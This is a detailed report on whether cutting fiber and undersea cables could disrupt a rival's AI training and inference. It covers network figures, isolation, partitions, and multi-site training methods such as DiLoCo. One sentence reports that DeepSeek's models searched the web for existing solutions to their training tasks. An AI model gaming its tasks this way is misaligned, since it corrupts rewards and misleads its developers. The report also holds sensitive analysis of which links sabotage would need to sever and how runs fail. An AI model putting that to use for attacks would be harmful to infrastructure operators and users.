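# Cutting fiber and undersea cables as a way to disrupt AI compute

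## How AI data centers are connected

AI data centers are buildings full of specialized chips that create and run AI models. Optical fiber, on land and under the sea, connects them to their users, their operators and one another. Fiber is much easier to break than a data center, and breaking it looks much less like an act of war. This raises the question of whether a state could disable a rival's AI computing by cutting its data links without attacking the buildings.

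*Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* (Mok, 2026) holds that the AI race depends on the resilience of undersea cables, which lends some support to the idea that cutting them could disrupt AI compute. Cutting cables would also suit Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI. But the effect of a cut depends on which link breaks and what the chips it connects are doing at the time.

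### From a phone to a chip and back

Suppose a user in Spain types a question to a chatbot, and the chips that will answer it sit in the middle of the United States. (Companies often answer from somewhere nearer. The long trip has the merit of passing through every part of the network.)

The phone sends the question by radio to the nearest cell tower, and fiber carries it the rest of the way, as TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions* explains. TeleGeography is a research firm that tracks the world's cables, and many of the figures that follow come from its analysts.

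An optical fiber is a strand of glass about as thick as a human hair. NYU ITP's *What is fiber?* defines it as a core surrounded by a cladding with a lower refractive index. Light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back into the core, so it follows the strand around bends. A laser at one end flashes billions of times per second, and a receiver at the other end turns the flashes back into data. Operators normally use strands in pairs, called fiber pairs, with one strand for each direction.

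One strand can carry many signals at once. Lasers of slightly different colors, or wavelengths, share the glass without interfering with one another. A tutorial by the network engineer Steenbergen adds that better equipment keeps raising what existing fiber can carry, with no digging. In one trial, which RCR Wireless News' *Ciena and Meta claim record subsea transmission speed* describes, the equipment maker Ciena and the social media company Meta sent 800 gigabits per second on a single wavelength through 16,608 km of Pacific cable. The whole fiber pair reached 18 terabits per second. (A terabit is a thousand gigabits, and a petabit is a thousand terabits.)

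The user's mobile carrier takes the question only as far as a point of presence, a site where networks meet. There it hands the data to the private network of the company that runs the service, or of the cloud company that rents out the chips. Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) describes a company backbone that runs from the data centers to the points of presence, where outside carriers connect. Amazon's cloud division has a private network of 9 million kilometers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Web Services to Build Transatlantic Cable Between Ireland and Maryland* (2025), and Microsoft has a separate network dedicated to linking its AI sites. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic rely on the big cloud companies for global reach, but Mauldin's *Connecting the AI Revolution* (2026) finds that both are also building private networks between their critical data centers.

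The question then travels from the point of presence over long-haul fiber, which links cities or data centers hundreds of kilometers apart. These routes mostly follow railways, highways and pipelines, because builders can get permission to dig there. Light weakens as it travels through the fiber, so an amplifier boosts it every several tens of kilometers. The standard type, the erbium-doped fiber amplifier, dates from the 1980s and strengthens the light without first converting it into an electrical signal.

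At the coast, the data enters a landing station, the building where a submarine cable joins the network on land. According to TeleGeography, the cable is about as wide as a garden hose for most of its length, with the fibers inside layers of metal and plastic. Manufacturers often add steel wire to the sections near shore, and crews often bury those sections one to three meters deep. In the deep ocean, the cable lies on the seabed.

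Submarine cables also need amplifiers, which have to be powered from shore through the cable itself. *What to Know About Transport Networks in 2026* (Miller, 2025) reports that this currently limits submarine cables to roughly 24 fiber pairs, whereas a conduit on land can hold thousands. This difference determines which AI jobs can cross an ocean.

On the American side, the data passes through another landing station and more long-haul fiber, then enters the campus and reaches a chip. The model computes its answer, which travels back over the same kind of route.

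### The submarine network in figures

*How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* (Burdette, 2026) lists 607 submarine cable systems in service worldwide and another 102 in planning as of September 2026. More than half of the systems on TeleGeography's map have several segments or branches, so one system can cross the sea more than once. Across the Atlantic, for example, 14 systems provide 18 separate crossings. The cables' total length was nearly 1.4 million kilometers in early 2024.

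Almost everyone who writes about submarine cables says that they carry 99% of intercontinental data. Mauldin (2023), in *Do Submarine Cables Account For Over 99% of Intercontinental Data Traffic?*, looked for the origin of this figure and found only one citation, which pointed back to TeleGeography's own website. The website relied on US government statistics about satellites, the newest of which described 2013. Mauldin still concludes that "over 99%" is true, but nobody can calculate the exact share without data on satellite traffic. The figure also covers only data that moves between continents. When a user in Chicago gets an answer from a data center in Iowa, the data may never pass through a submarine cable, in which case cutting cables at sea would not interrupt the exchange.

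Capacity per cable has grown quickly, mainly because builders have put in more fiber. *Inside Petal* (Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell, 2026) traces this growth in Meta's Atlantic cables, from eight fiber pairs in Marea to 16 in Amitié and 24 in Anjana, the first transatlantic system to reach 0.5 petabits per second. Petal, which Meta expects to bring into service between France and the United States in 2029, should carry one petabit per second. It also has 24 pairs, but each fiber contains two light-carrying cores. In the Pacific, Meta's *Introducing the Candle Subsea Cable* (2025) lists capacities of 260 terabits per second for Echo, 290 for Apricot and 570 for Candle, which is planned for 2028.

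Such headline numbers usually refer to a cable's potential capacity, which is what it could carry if its owners installed all the equipment it can take at both ends. Its lit capacity, the amount in operation, is often lower because the equipment is expensive and owners add it as demand grows.

### Who owns the cables

Telephone companies used to build submarine cables in consortia. In the late 1990s, entrepreneurs began to build private cables and sell the capacity. Both models still exist, but most of the money now comes from the companies that build AI data centers.

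TeleGeography's "content providers" category includes Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, along with AI developers and smaller cloud firms. These companies used 6.3 petabits per second of international capacity in 2025, more than triple their 2021 level and 75% of all the capacity in use, according to Mauldin (2026) in *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*. The list includes more than 60 cables in which Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have publicly disclosed a stake, up from 20 in the first edition in 2017.

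An Atlantic cable can cost around 400 million euros, according to an interview with Luis Colasante of the network operator Colt that Bryan (2026) cites in *Infrastructure, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*. That makes it a poor investment for anyone hoping to sell bandwidth, since prices keep falling while running costs stay high. But the largest users eventually switch from leasing capacity to investing in new cables, because they then get it at cost and in large blocks, as Brodsky (2026) explains in *Building Tomorrow's Internet*. Brodsky puts the value of cables due to enter service from 2026 to 2029 at more than $16 billion. Meta (2025) describes Waterworth, a cable project of more than 50,000 km, as a multi-billion-dollar investment.

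Companies will probably keep building undersea cables. Mauldin (2026), in *Forecasting the Next 10 Years of Submarine Cable Investment and Kilometers*, expects about $5 billion of investment a year through 2035 and more than a million kilometers of new cable, while owners may retire some 450,000 km. Assessments of cable cutting that rely on a map of today's network will therefore soon be out of date.

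Smaller users have often benefited when content providers finance cables, because the providers commonly sell or swap the fiber pairs they don't need. AI may be changing that. Blackman (2026) reports in *This is the crunch* that the network operator EXA Infrastructure has warned that transatlantic capacity is running out much earlier than forecast, as the largest cloud companies hold back capacity for their own AI projects. EXA sells capacity and is building a 500-terabit cable, so it has a commercial interest in making this claim.

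### Distance and delay

Light travels through fiber at roughly 203,000 kilometers per second, about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum (Brodsky, 2025, *It's Time To Learn About Latency*). Each kilometer of fiber therefore adds about 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) of delay.

| Length of fiber | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 0.5 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 1,000 km | 5 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
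| 10,000 km | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |

These are minimum figures. Routers and congestion add to them, and the fiber between two cities is always longer than a straight line. Land routes follow existing corridors, and submarine routes avoid fishing grounds and earthquake zones.

By the same arithmetic, if a cable breaks and its traffic moves to a path 4,000 km longer, each round trip takes about 40 milliseconds more. Someone waiting for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice, but two groups of chips that had to wait for each other thousands of times during one job would be delayed by that much every time.

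### Training, inference and the network inside the campus

Chips in an AI data center do two kinds of work, training and inference. A training run is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference is running the finished model to do tasks or answer requests, such as the one from the user in Spain. Some sites do both, and Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* defines an AI data center as a facility for training and running models.

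Inference for customers depends on outside network links much more than training does. Every customer request needs a working link, whereas most training traffic passes between the chips.

A cluster is a set of AI chips networked tightly enough to work on one job. It may fill part of a building or spread over several. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a cluster that will connect tens of thousands of chips in several buildings within one region. Its power capacity will be one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

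Meta's *RoCE network distributed AI training at scale* (2024) describes a design in which each training rack connects to two independent networks. The backend network carries the training traffic between chips. The frontend network carries incoming data, logs and checkpoints (copies of the unfinished model that let a run resume after a failure). The fiber that leaves the campus is separate from the backend network, so cutting it outside the campus leaves the connections between chips intact.

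Meta's system for joining clusters across neighboring regions carries 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions, according to Techstrong IT. The lower figure equals the capacity of 32 transatlantic cables of Anjana's size, and is about two and a half times all the international capacity that the world's content providers used in 2025. Nobody could run a cluster of that design across an ocean on today's cables. When a job of this kind depends on fiber between sites, the fiber is on land, where a conduit can hold thousands of fiber pairs.

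### Isolation, partition and degradation

Three terms for the effects of a cable break are narrower and more useful than "cut off", which news reports tend to use regardless of what happened. An invented company can illustrate the three terms.

Isolation is the loss of every data link between a campus and the outside world. For example, if a campus has two fiber routes to the nearest city and a flood destroys both, customers cannot reach the models there and operators cannot log in from elsewhere, but the chips still have power and the network between them still works.

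A partition occurs when sites working on the same job lose the links between them but each site keeps running. For example, a company might be training a single model at two campuses 300 km apart when the fiber between them fails. Both campuses can still reach the internet by other routes, but they can't exchange results fast enough to continue the job as planned, so the company must pause it or carry on with fewer chips.

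Degradation means that service continues, but with less bandwidth, more latency or more errors. If the company's overseas customers reach its models through four submarine cables and one breaks, their requests move to the other three. Answers arrive a little later, and some requests may fail at busy hours.

In all three cases the chips, their cooling and the stored weights survive. The harm from a cut lasts only until the operator reroutes traffic or a crew splices the fiber, plus whatever time the interrupted job needs to recover. If a fire destroys a hall of the same company's chips, however, that computing capacity is gone until the company can buy and install replacements.

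## What isolation does to a training run on one campus

If every data link out of a campus fails while a company is training a model entirely on that campus, the run could carry on, perhaps until it finished, provided its data and software are on site. The chips would still have power and could still reach one another. Whether the run would continue depends less on bandwidth than on routine details, such as where the company keeps its login server. A run spread over several sites would be far more fragile.

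### What a run needs from outside

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled staff among the things a country needs to develop AI. A single training run also needs software and somewhere to save its checkpoints.

Several things a training run needs don't come through fiber. The chips are in place before the run begins, and spares arrive by truck. Electricity comes through power lines and cooling water through pipes. The power and cooling equipment needs a person or system to control it, but the controls can be on the campus.

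The heavy traffic between the chips also stays on the campus. In tensor parallelism, a common method, chips split individual matrix multiplications and have to synchronize after every one or two of them, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains.

Whether a run can still save checkpoints depends on where they are stored. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a typical cluster in which the frontend network carries both checkpoints and internet traffic. Losing the internet does not affect checkpoint storage on the campus, but the run loses access to storage in another city.

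### Loading the training data

The training data does have to reach the campus, but it can get there before the run begins. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a data set of 30 trillion tokens, stored at 4 bytes each:

- 30 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 120 terabytes, or 960,000 gigabits.
- 960,000 gigabits ÷ 400 gigabits per second = 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes.

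A single 400-gigabit link could therefore deliver all the text in 40 minutes, and a 10-gigabit link would need a little over a day. The text is also easy to store. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes storage servers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that each hold twenty 15-terabyte drives. The whole data set would fill less than half of one.

Images and video take more room. A data set 100 times as large would need 40 of these servers and take almost three days to load, which is still a small delay at the start of a run that lasts months.

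A company could also stream the text from elsewhere during the run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained for about two months, according to Epoch AI. A run of that length that read all 30 trillion tokens once would need an average of 185 megabits per second, about the speed of a good home internet connection. Cutting most of a campus's links would therefore have almost no effect on such a run. An attacker would have to cut all of them, and even then a satellite link might be enough to replace them.

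### Breakdowns and staff

Large clusters fail often, whether or not their cables are cut. A typical chip works for 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, or around ten years, but a cluster of 30,000 chips has a failure about every three hours. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives the same interval for clusters with tens of thousands of chips. A campus of that size would probably have about eight failures during a day of isolation.

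*MoFa* (2025) describes the usual recovery procedure, in which software detects the fault, isolates it and resumes the run from the latest checkpoint. This works without an outside link if the checkpoints, the recovery software and any spare machines are on the campus. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes an automated recovery system that identified more than 44,000 failures in three months. One three-month run on 9,600 chips still spent up to 97% of its time training.

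Automated runs still need engineers, though. ByteDance's engineers keep changing the data, algorithms and code during runs that last several months. An isolated run would continue without these changes, but the finished model might be somewhat worse. A fault that the software couldn't fix would be more serious. If everyone who understood it worked in another city, the run couldn't resume until one of them arrived.

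### Services that a campus may depend on

The remaining risk comes from small, easily overlooked services that the run uses. A campus may depend on any of the following:

| Outside dependency | What happens in isolation | What keeps the run going |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | Nobody can sign in, including technicians on site | Emergency accounts that work locally |
| Keys and credentials | Programs lose access to storage once their credentials expire | A key server on the campus |
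| Name lookup | Machines can't find one another by name, even in the same building | Name servers on the campus |
| Remote monitoring and control | Operators can't see faults or restart jobs | A local control system and someone on shift |
| Code repositories | The current job continues, but a restart fails if it has to download anything | Local copies of all software |
| Remote storage | The run can't read new data or save checkpoints | Storage on the campus |
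| Staff in another city | Nobody can diagnose an unusual fault | Engineers who can get to the site |

Some of these would stop a run within minutes, but others would have no effect until the next restart, which might be three hours away on a large cluster. An operator could easily see a run continue through the first hour of isolation and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

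The closest thing to a real test was on October 4, 2021, when Facebook (now Meta) accidentally disconnected all its data centers. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by the network company Cloudflare, says it looked as if someone had "pulled the cables".

According to Facebook (2021), the outage began during routine maintenance of its private backbone. Someone issued a command to check available capacity, and it took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had a tool for blocking such mistakes, but a bug prevented it from working.

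A second failure followed. Facebook's name servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, were in smaller facilities closer to users. Facebook had designed these servers to stop announcing their location to the rest of the internet when they could not reach the data centers. They did so, and nobody could reach them even though they were still working.

Engineers couldn't get in remotely either, because both their normal access and the separate emergency network were down. The loss of name lookup had also broken many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook sent people to the data centers, where security measures slowed them by making the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reported that employees were also locked out of their offices and could not use the company's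 login system.

After the backbone was restored, Facebook had to bring its services back gradually because power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge could have overloaded the electrical systems. The company had practiced staged recovery in its "storm" drills, but never for the loss of the whole backbone. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) gives the length of the outage as about six hours, while Data Center Dynamics gives seven.

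Power use probably fell because the servers had no user requests to handle. A training run works from stored data, so it would not have gone idle for that reason. But Facebook did not report what happened to its training jobs that day, so the outage is better evidence about regaining control of a campus than about training.

A cable cut would need a repair crew, whereas Facebook's engineers could fix their outage by changing settings. But Facebook lost contact with every data center at once. A company cut off from one campus would still have its tools, its offices and its other data centers.

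Meta has kept adding to its drills. Its *Lights out systems on validating instant power loss readiness* (2026) describes a drill for sudden power loss at a data center, which is harsher than isolation because the machines stop.

### When the control service fails and the machines don't

Many companies train on rented machines, which they start and stop through the cloud provider's control service. On October 19 and 20, 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud division disrupted that service in Northern Virginia, but machines that were already running there "remained healthy" throughout, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The outage began when an automated system left an empty entry in the name records of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend.

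The outage disrupted launches of new machines. Amazon's control software has to check in with every physical server every few minutes, and these checks relied on DynamoDB. As the checks failed, the software gradually stopped treating the servers as available. Amazon restored DynamoDB in under three hours, but the backlog then overwhelmed the control software, and launches did not fully recover until 14 hours after the outage began. A training run on tens of thousands of chips would typically have four or five breakdowns in that time. It could have replaced broken machines with spares that were already running, but without spares it might have stopped at the first breakdown that needed a new machine.

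As the outage went on, credentials expired on some clusters of Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse service. Amazon's automation tried to replace the underlying machines in response, but no replacements could start, so the clusters stayed unusable. The last of them returned more than 28 hours after the outage began.

Google had a milder outage of this kind in May 2025, when a faulty configuration change delayed the creation and deletion of virtual machines for 8 hours and 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025). Machines already running were again unaffected. A campus that loses its link to a distant control service is in much the same position as one whose control service has failed, although neither outage involved a broken cable.

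### Why reinforcement learning is more exposed

The training run described so far is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a fixed body of text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. To learn programming, for example, the model edits files and runs commands on a test machine, known as a sandbox. Other software then tests the result and assigns a score, called a reward. If the sandbox is off campus, every command and every result has to cross the campus boundary.

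DeepSeek's sandboxes run on ordinary processors, separate from the AI chips, and some of them can reach outside networks. When DeepSeek's own machines pass 80% utilization, some new sandboxes go to rented cloud machines instead. Losing the cloud machines would therefore reduce DeepSeek's capacity at busy times but not shut down the whole system. The sandbox files that were active in one week took up more than 130 terabytes, slightly more than all the text in the example above. These files also fit on a campus, but the collection keeps changing.

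Isolation is a harder problem for models that are learning to use the web. *SearchArt* (2026) and *OpenWebRL* (2026) both describe training on live web services, where connections fail even on a normal day. If the campus were cut off, training could use only the web pages and search results already saved there.

Continuing a training run on an isolated campus may be worse than stopping it. Huang and colleagues warn that when supporting services fail, the model fails its tasks and receives incorrect rewards. It might learn, for instance, that searching the web is pointless. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) raises the same concern and recommends caching and backup data sources. OpenWebRL's software records whether the model or the network caused each failure. Even programming tasks that look self-contained can depend on the network. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026)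 graded 500 reference solutions at Amazon, and 11 received a different verdict when the sandboxes had no outgoing network access.

The sensible response would be to pause the run or return to a checkpoint from before the cut. DeepSeek can already freeze its sandboxes and resume them later, because it often interrupts training jobs to free their chips for other work.

Developers also have their own reasons to bring all this inside. Amazon began with a hosted sandbox service, ran into its limits, and moved the sandboxes to its training cluster. It now blocks outgoing traffic from its programming sandboxes by default. DeepSeek restricts internet access because its models searched online for existing solutions to their tasks. In *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), training a search model on a local copy of Wikipedia was 13 times faster than training one on live Google results, and the locally trained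 model kept over 96% of the performance. A small model trained in *SearchGym*'s (2026) simulated search environment beat a web-trained rival by an average of 10.6%.

These results come from research models. Saved websites also don't change over time or behave like complex live applications, as *Weblica* (2026) acknowledges. A developer that trains a model to handle current events or operate other companies' software would therefore still lose something if its campus were cut off.

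### How long a run would last

A pretraining run could probably continue to the end if its data, checkpoints, software and services are on the campus and engineers can drive there. Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months. Someone could then carry the trained model out on a single drive, without a network connection, because a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes.

Without engineers nearby, the same run would last until it hit a fault that the software couldn't handle, perhaps hours or days later. If it depended on a distant control service to replace broken machines, it might last only until the first serious breakdown. A run that relied on remote storage could stop within minutes, and reinforcement learning on live websites would stop making useful progress almost immediately.

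The remedies cost little compared with the chips, and a company can disconnect a campus on purpose to find out what it has missed. Some operators go further and never connect their clusters to the public internet. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes language model training at three US nuclear weapons laboratories on classified machines, including the supercomputer El Capitan. Restricted data stays at the laboratory it came from, but the laboratories exchange model weights over a network. Cutting the links between them would interrupt their joint training, though each laboratory would keep its own machines and data.

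Commercial developers may also isolate their networks to prevent theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for developing, training and internally using the most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. It also calls for software that runs alongside the weights to be tested and approved in advance, which rules out downloading code during a run.

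The term "air-gapped" can mislead here because the SL5 standard allows encrypted links between a company's data centers and its offices. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) reserves the term for systems with no physical connection, where people move all data by hand. Under SL5, a cut could still separate engineers in San Francisco from a cluster elsewhere. But the standard requires each group of machines with direct access to the weights to be in a single facility, and a training run there could continue without the link. If leading developers adopt such rules for their most valuable models, the runs a rival would most want to stop will be among the hardest to stop by cutting cables.

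## When training is spread across distant sites

A training run spread over several sites uses the fiber between them at every step. If that fiber breaks, the run can stop within seconds, even though every site still has power, data and staff. How much time the developer loses depends on how the run divides its work and whether some sites can continue without the others.

### How several sites train one model

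The usual way to spread a run over distant sites is data parallelism. Each site works on different training data with the same model, and each step goes like this:

1. Each site runs its share of the data through the model and computes a gradient, the proposed change to the weights.
2. The sites exchange their gradients over the fiber and average them.
3. Every site applies the same average, so all the sites start the next step with identical weights.

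No site can begin the next step until the exchange is over. *Agora* (2026) notes that a single slow or failed device therefore stalls the whole run.

The alternative to data parallelism between sites is pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds different layers of the model and passes its results to the next site. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta chooses between the two. Meta has used data parallelism between buildings because slow links hinder it least, and has kept tensor parallelism and other methods that demand more of the network within a small area. But for models that contain many specialized sub-networks (experts), pipelines between buildings can be faster. The choice matters after a cut because each site in a pipeline has only part of the model.

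A simple formula gives the time each exchange takes:

**synchronization time = data sent ÷ bandwidth + latency**

The amount of data depends on the size of the model, and the latency depends mostly on the length of the fiber.

### A 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a hypothetical training run that would use 10 gigawatts, more than any single site could easily get at the time. The run is spread across 23 sites near power plants with spare capacity, connected in a ring by 4,800 km of fiber.

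The model has 72 trillion parameters, or weights, and learns from 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. Each step covers about 1.1 billion tokens, since larger steps would bring sharply diminishing returns. That makes 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Neighboring sites have links of 6 petabits per second, so one synchronization works out as follows:

- 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits = 1.15 petabits.
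- 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second = 0.19 seconds.
- 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 0.024 seconds.
- 0.19 + 0.024 = about 0.22 seconds.

Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer than on one campus. Links of 6 petabits per second are no longer unusual, since Meta's system for connecting neighboring regions carries 16 to 48.

The same arithmetic shows what happens if the links lose most of their bandwidth:

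| Bandwidth between neighbors | Synchronization | Whole step | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 petabits per second | 0.22 seconds | 5.0 seconds | 105 days |
| 0.6 petabits per second | 1.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 140 days |
| 0.06 petabits per second | 19 seconds | 24 seconds | 500 days |

Throughput falls to about three quarters of its normal level with a tenth of the bandwidth, and to about a fifth with a hundredth. Distance matters much less. Doubling the length of the ring would add only 0.024 seconds, or about half a percent, to each step.

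The table pessimistically assumes that the chips do nothing while the gradients travel. A site can send the gradients for the last layers of the model while it is still computing those for the earlier layers. With perfect overlap, the run would not slow down until the links had lost about 96% of their bandwidth, the point at which an exchange starts to take longer than the computation. Real software can't overlap everything, but a developer that did this well might see little slowdown from a 90% loss. At a hundredth of the bandwidth, an exchange would take 19 seconds and the computation only 4.8, so even perfect overlap would leave throughput at most a quarter of normal.

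### One break in the ring, and two

A ring provides two paths between any pair of sites, so if one link breaks, all 23 sites can still reach one another. If the software simply sent the broken link's traffic the other way around the ring, every surviving link would carry about twice as much data, synchronization would take a little over 0.4 seconds, and each step would take about 4% longer.

A second break, in a different link, would cut the line in two and partition the run. The sites would probably still have ordinary internet connections, but these are far too slow. The run has to send 1.15 petabits every five seconds, which would take 32 hours over a 10-gigabit connection.

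A degraded link can slow training more than a failed one. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) simulated training on 96 chips in one cluster and reduced the bandwidth of one link at a time. Removing 25% of a link's bandwidth slowed training by at most 1.8% on average, but removing 75% slowed it by up to 34.8%. In some cases a complete failure slowed training less, because the network then rerouted the traffic. The same would be true of Epoch AI's ring, where one link at a hundredth of its normal bandwidth would make every exchange take 19 seconds. The operator would do better to switch that link off and use the other 22.

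The network also has to detect the break. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) warns that traditional routing can take several seconds to detect a failure and recover, and proposes adding a protocol that detects one in milliseconds. A delay of several seconds would set this run back only a step or two, unless it made the training software stop and restart. Restarts are slow on large clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that recovering from a failure stalled conventional training at Meta for about 10 minutes.

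### What companies have built

Google was early to train across sites. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* reported that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra in multiple data centers, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all planning to spread large runs over several campuses. For Gemini 2.5, Google split the training data among several buildings near one another, according to Epoch AI.

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. Li and colleagues report that only 11.3% of the traffic passed between buildings. Meta now wants to train on millions of chips in regions that may be more than 200 km apart. It has built a test network that uses spools of up to 500 km of fiber to simulate the distance between sites.

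The chipmaker NVIDIA reported training a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, first in one data center and then split between two about 1,000 km apart. The split run kept over 96% of the original throughput. NVIDIA first combined the gradients within each data center, exchanged only the combined results over the long link, and then distributed the average inside each site. It also sent the data in pieces while the chips kept computing. The round trip between sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for that distance, but this delay slowed training only slightly.

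Microsoft has gone furthest in building a permanent network for this purpose. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two AI data centers, with more to follow, that can work together on a single training job. They are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft built them so far apart because of where land and power were available. It has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, some of it new and some bought years earlier for other uses. Microsoft acknowledges that if one part of the exchange is slow, the rest of the chips sit idle. The announcement includes no measured speed for a run across both sites, so NVIDIA's test is better evidence of what such a link can do.

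Smaller companies can now buy similar systems. In 2026, the AI infrastructure provider WhiteFiber linked two data centers over 83 km of fiber at 136 terabits per second, according to WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). That link could send the gradients of a model the size of NVIDIA's in 0.04 seconds. DriveNets, which supplied the network, claims it is the first commercial system of its kind, according to Telecompaper's *DriveNets partners WhiteFiber to deploy logical AI supercluster*.

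All these companies have an interest in making long-distance training sound easy, but the results match the calculations. Distance is a minor obstacle if the links have enough bandwidth, so these runs depend on links that ordinary internet connections can't replace.

### Training that synchronizes rarely

Some methods need far less communication. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), each site trains alone for many steps, then shares the total change in its weights since the last exchange. The sites update the shared model using the average of these changes plus momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward. This produces a much better model than plain averaging.

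Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo worked with up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut the bandwidth requirement by a factor of 500 with a small loss in performance. At 4.8 seconds a step, 500 steps take 40 minutes. A break in the connection that fell entirely between two exchanges would not affect such a run.

DiLoCo gets less efficient as sites are added. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. The original method also requires every site to take part in each exchange, so if one is missing, the others eventually have to wait.

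Google DeepMind removed that requirement in April 2026 with a training method called Decoupled DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trade-off in databases. When the connection between two copies of a database fails, the operator can either keep the copies identical or keep using both. Ordinary training stops to keep the copies of the model identical, while Decoupled DiLoCo continues training and lets them differ for a while.

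It divides the chips into groups called learners, which can be at different sites and never wait for one another. A central program, the synchronizer, merges their work. The model is split into 24 fragments, and the synchronizer handles one per step, so it gets to each fragment every 24 steps. It collects that fragment from the available learners, merges the versions and sends the result back. Learners that have processed more data generally get more weight in the merge, and missing learners get none.

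In most of the experiments, the synchronizer could proceed with a single learner, but it waited briefly for others if there was time. In a test with chips of different speeds, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 without this wait and recovered to 37.0 with it.

Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, gives two headline comparisons with conventional training. Both come from simulations:

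- **Bandwidth:** Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centers, compared with 198 for data parallelism. These figures are for a model with 5 billion parameters, one-second steps and chips that spend 95% of their time computing. They also depend on compressing the updates to 4 bits per value. Without compression, the requirement was 3.3 gigabits per second, which is still 60 times less.
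- **Useful work:** With 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 27% for conventional training. But the 27% is for a system that stops completely at every failure. A conventional system that could drop broken machines and continue reached 58%.

The simulations covered chip failures, not cable breaks, and the synchronizer ran on separate processors that the team expected to be very reliable. A cable break that cut off the synchronizer or separated its parts would be a harder test.

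The team also ran a real experiment, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was about as fast as with the same method in a single data center. Conventional training over the same links was more than 10 times slower, although the team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved bandwidth.

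If the method worked for Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, the sites would exchange a 24th of the weights at each step, at 4 bits per weight, or 12 terabits instead of 1,150. Even with a hundredth of the planned bandwidth, the exchange would take about 0.2 seconds, and a bandwidth loss that stretched the conventional run to 500 days would barely slow this run. This is a big extrapolation, though, because the model is 6,000 times as large as the one in the experiment.

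The effect on model quality is also uncertain. Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training, apparently a smaller loss than Epoch AI describes for DiLoCo. But benchmark scores for small models are noisy, so a modest loss could go undetected. Meta considers only methods that leave the results of training unchanged, because approximations would make it harder for its researchers to improve and debug their models. A rival's largest training run today may therefore still stop when a link fails.

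### What an operator can do after a partition

Suppose a company is 40 days into a 100-day training run at two campuses, one with 60% of its chips and the other with 40%. A landslide breaks all the fiber between them, and repairs take a week. The company can pause the run, continue at one campus, or train at both separately and merge the results later.

Pausing is the simplest option, but it delays training by the full seven days. It may also lose the work done since the last checkpoint (*SHIFT*, 2025), though that loss is usually small next to a week's delay. Idle chips are expensive. The server racks in Epoch AI's design would cost about $150 billion, or roughly $80 million a day if they last five years, so most companies would find other work for them, such as answering customers' requests.

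If the company continues at the larger campus, the run goes at about 60% of its normal speed and loses 2.8 days instead of seven. The smaller campus can do other jobs in the meantime. Meta has built software that does something similar within a cluster. When a chip or server fails, the software removes only the group of machines that contains it, and the other groups keep training. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, this raised the share of time spent on effective training from 44% to 80% without meaningfully reducing the model's accuracy.

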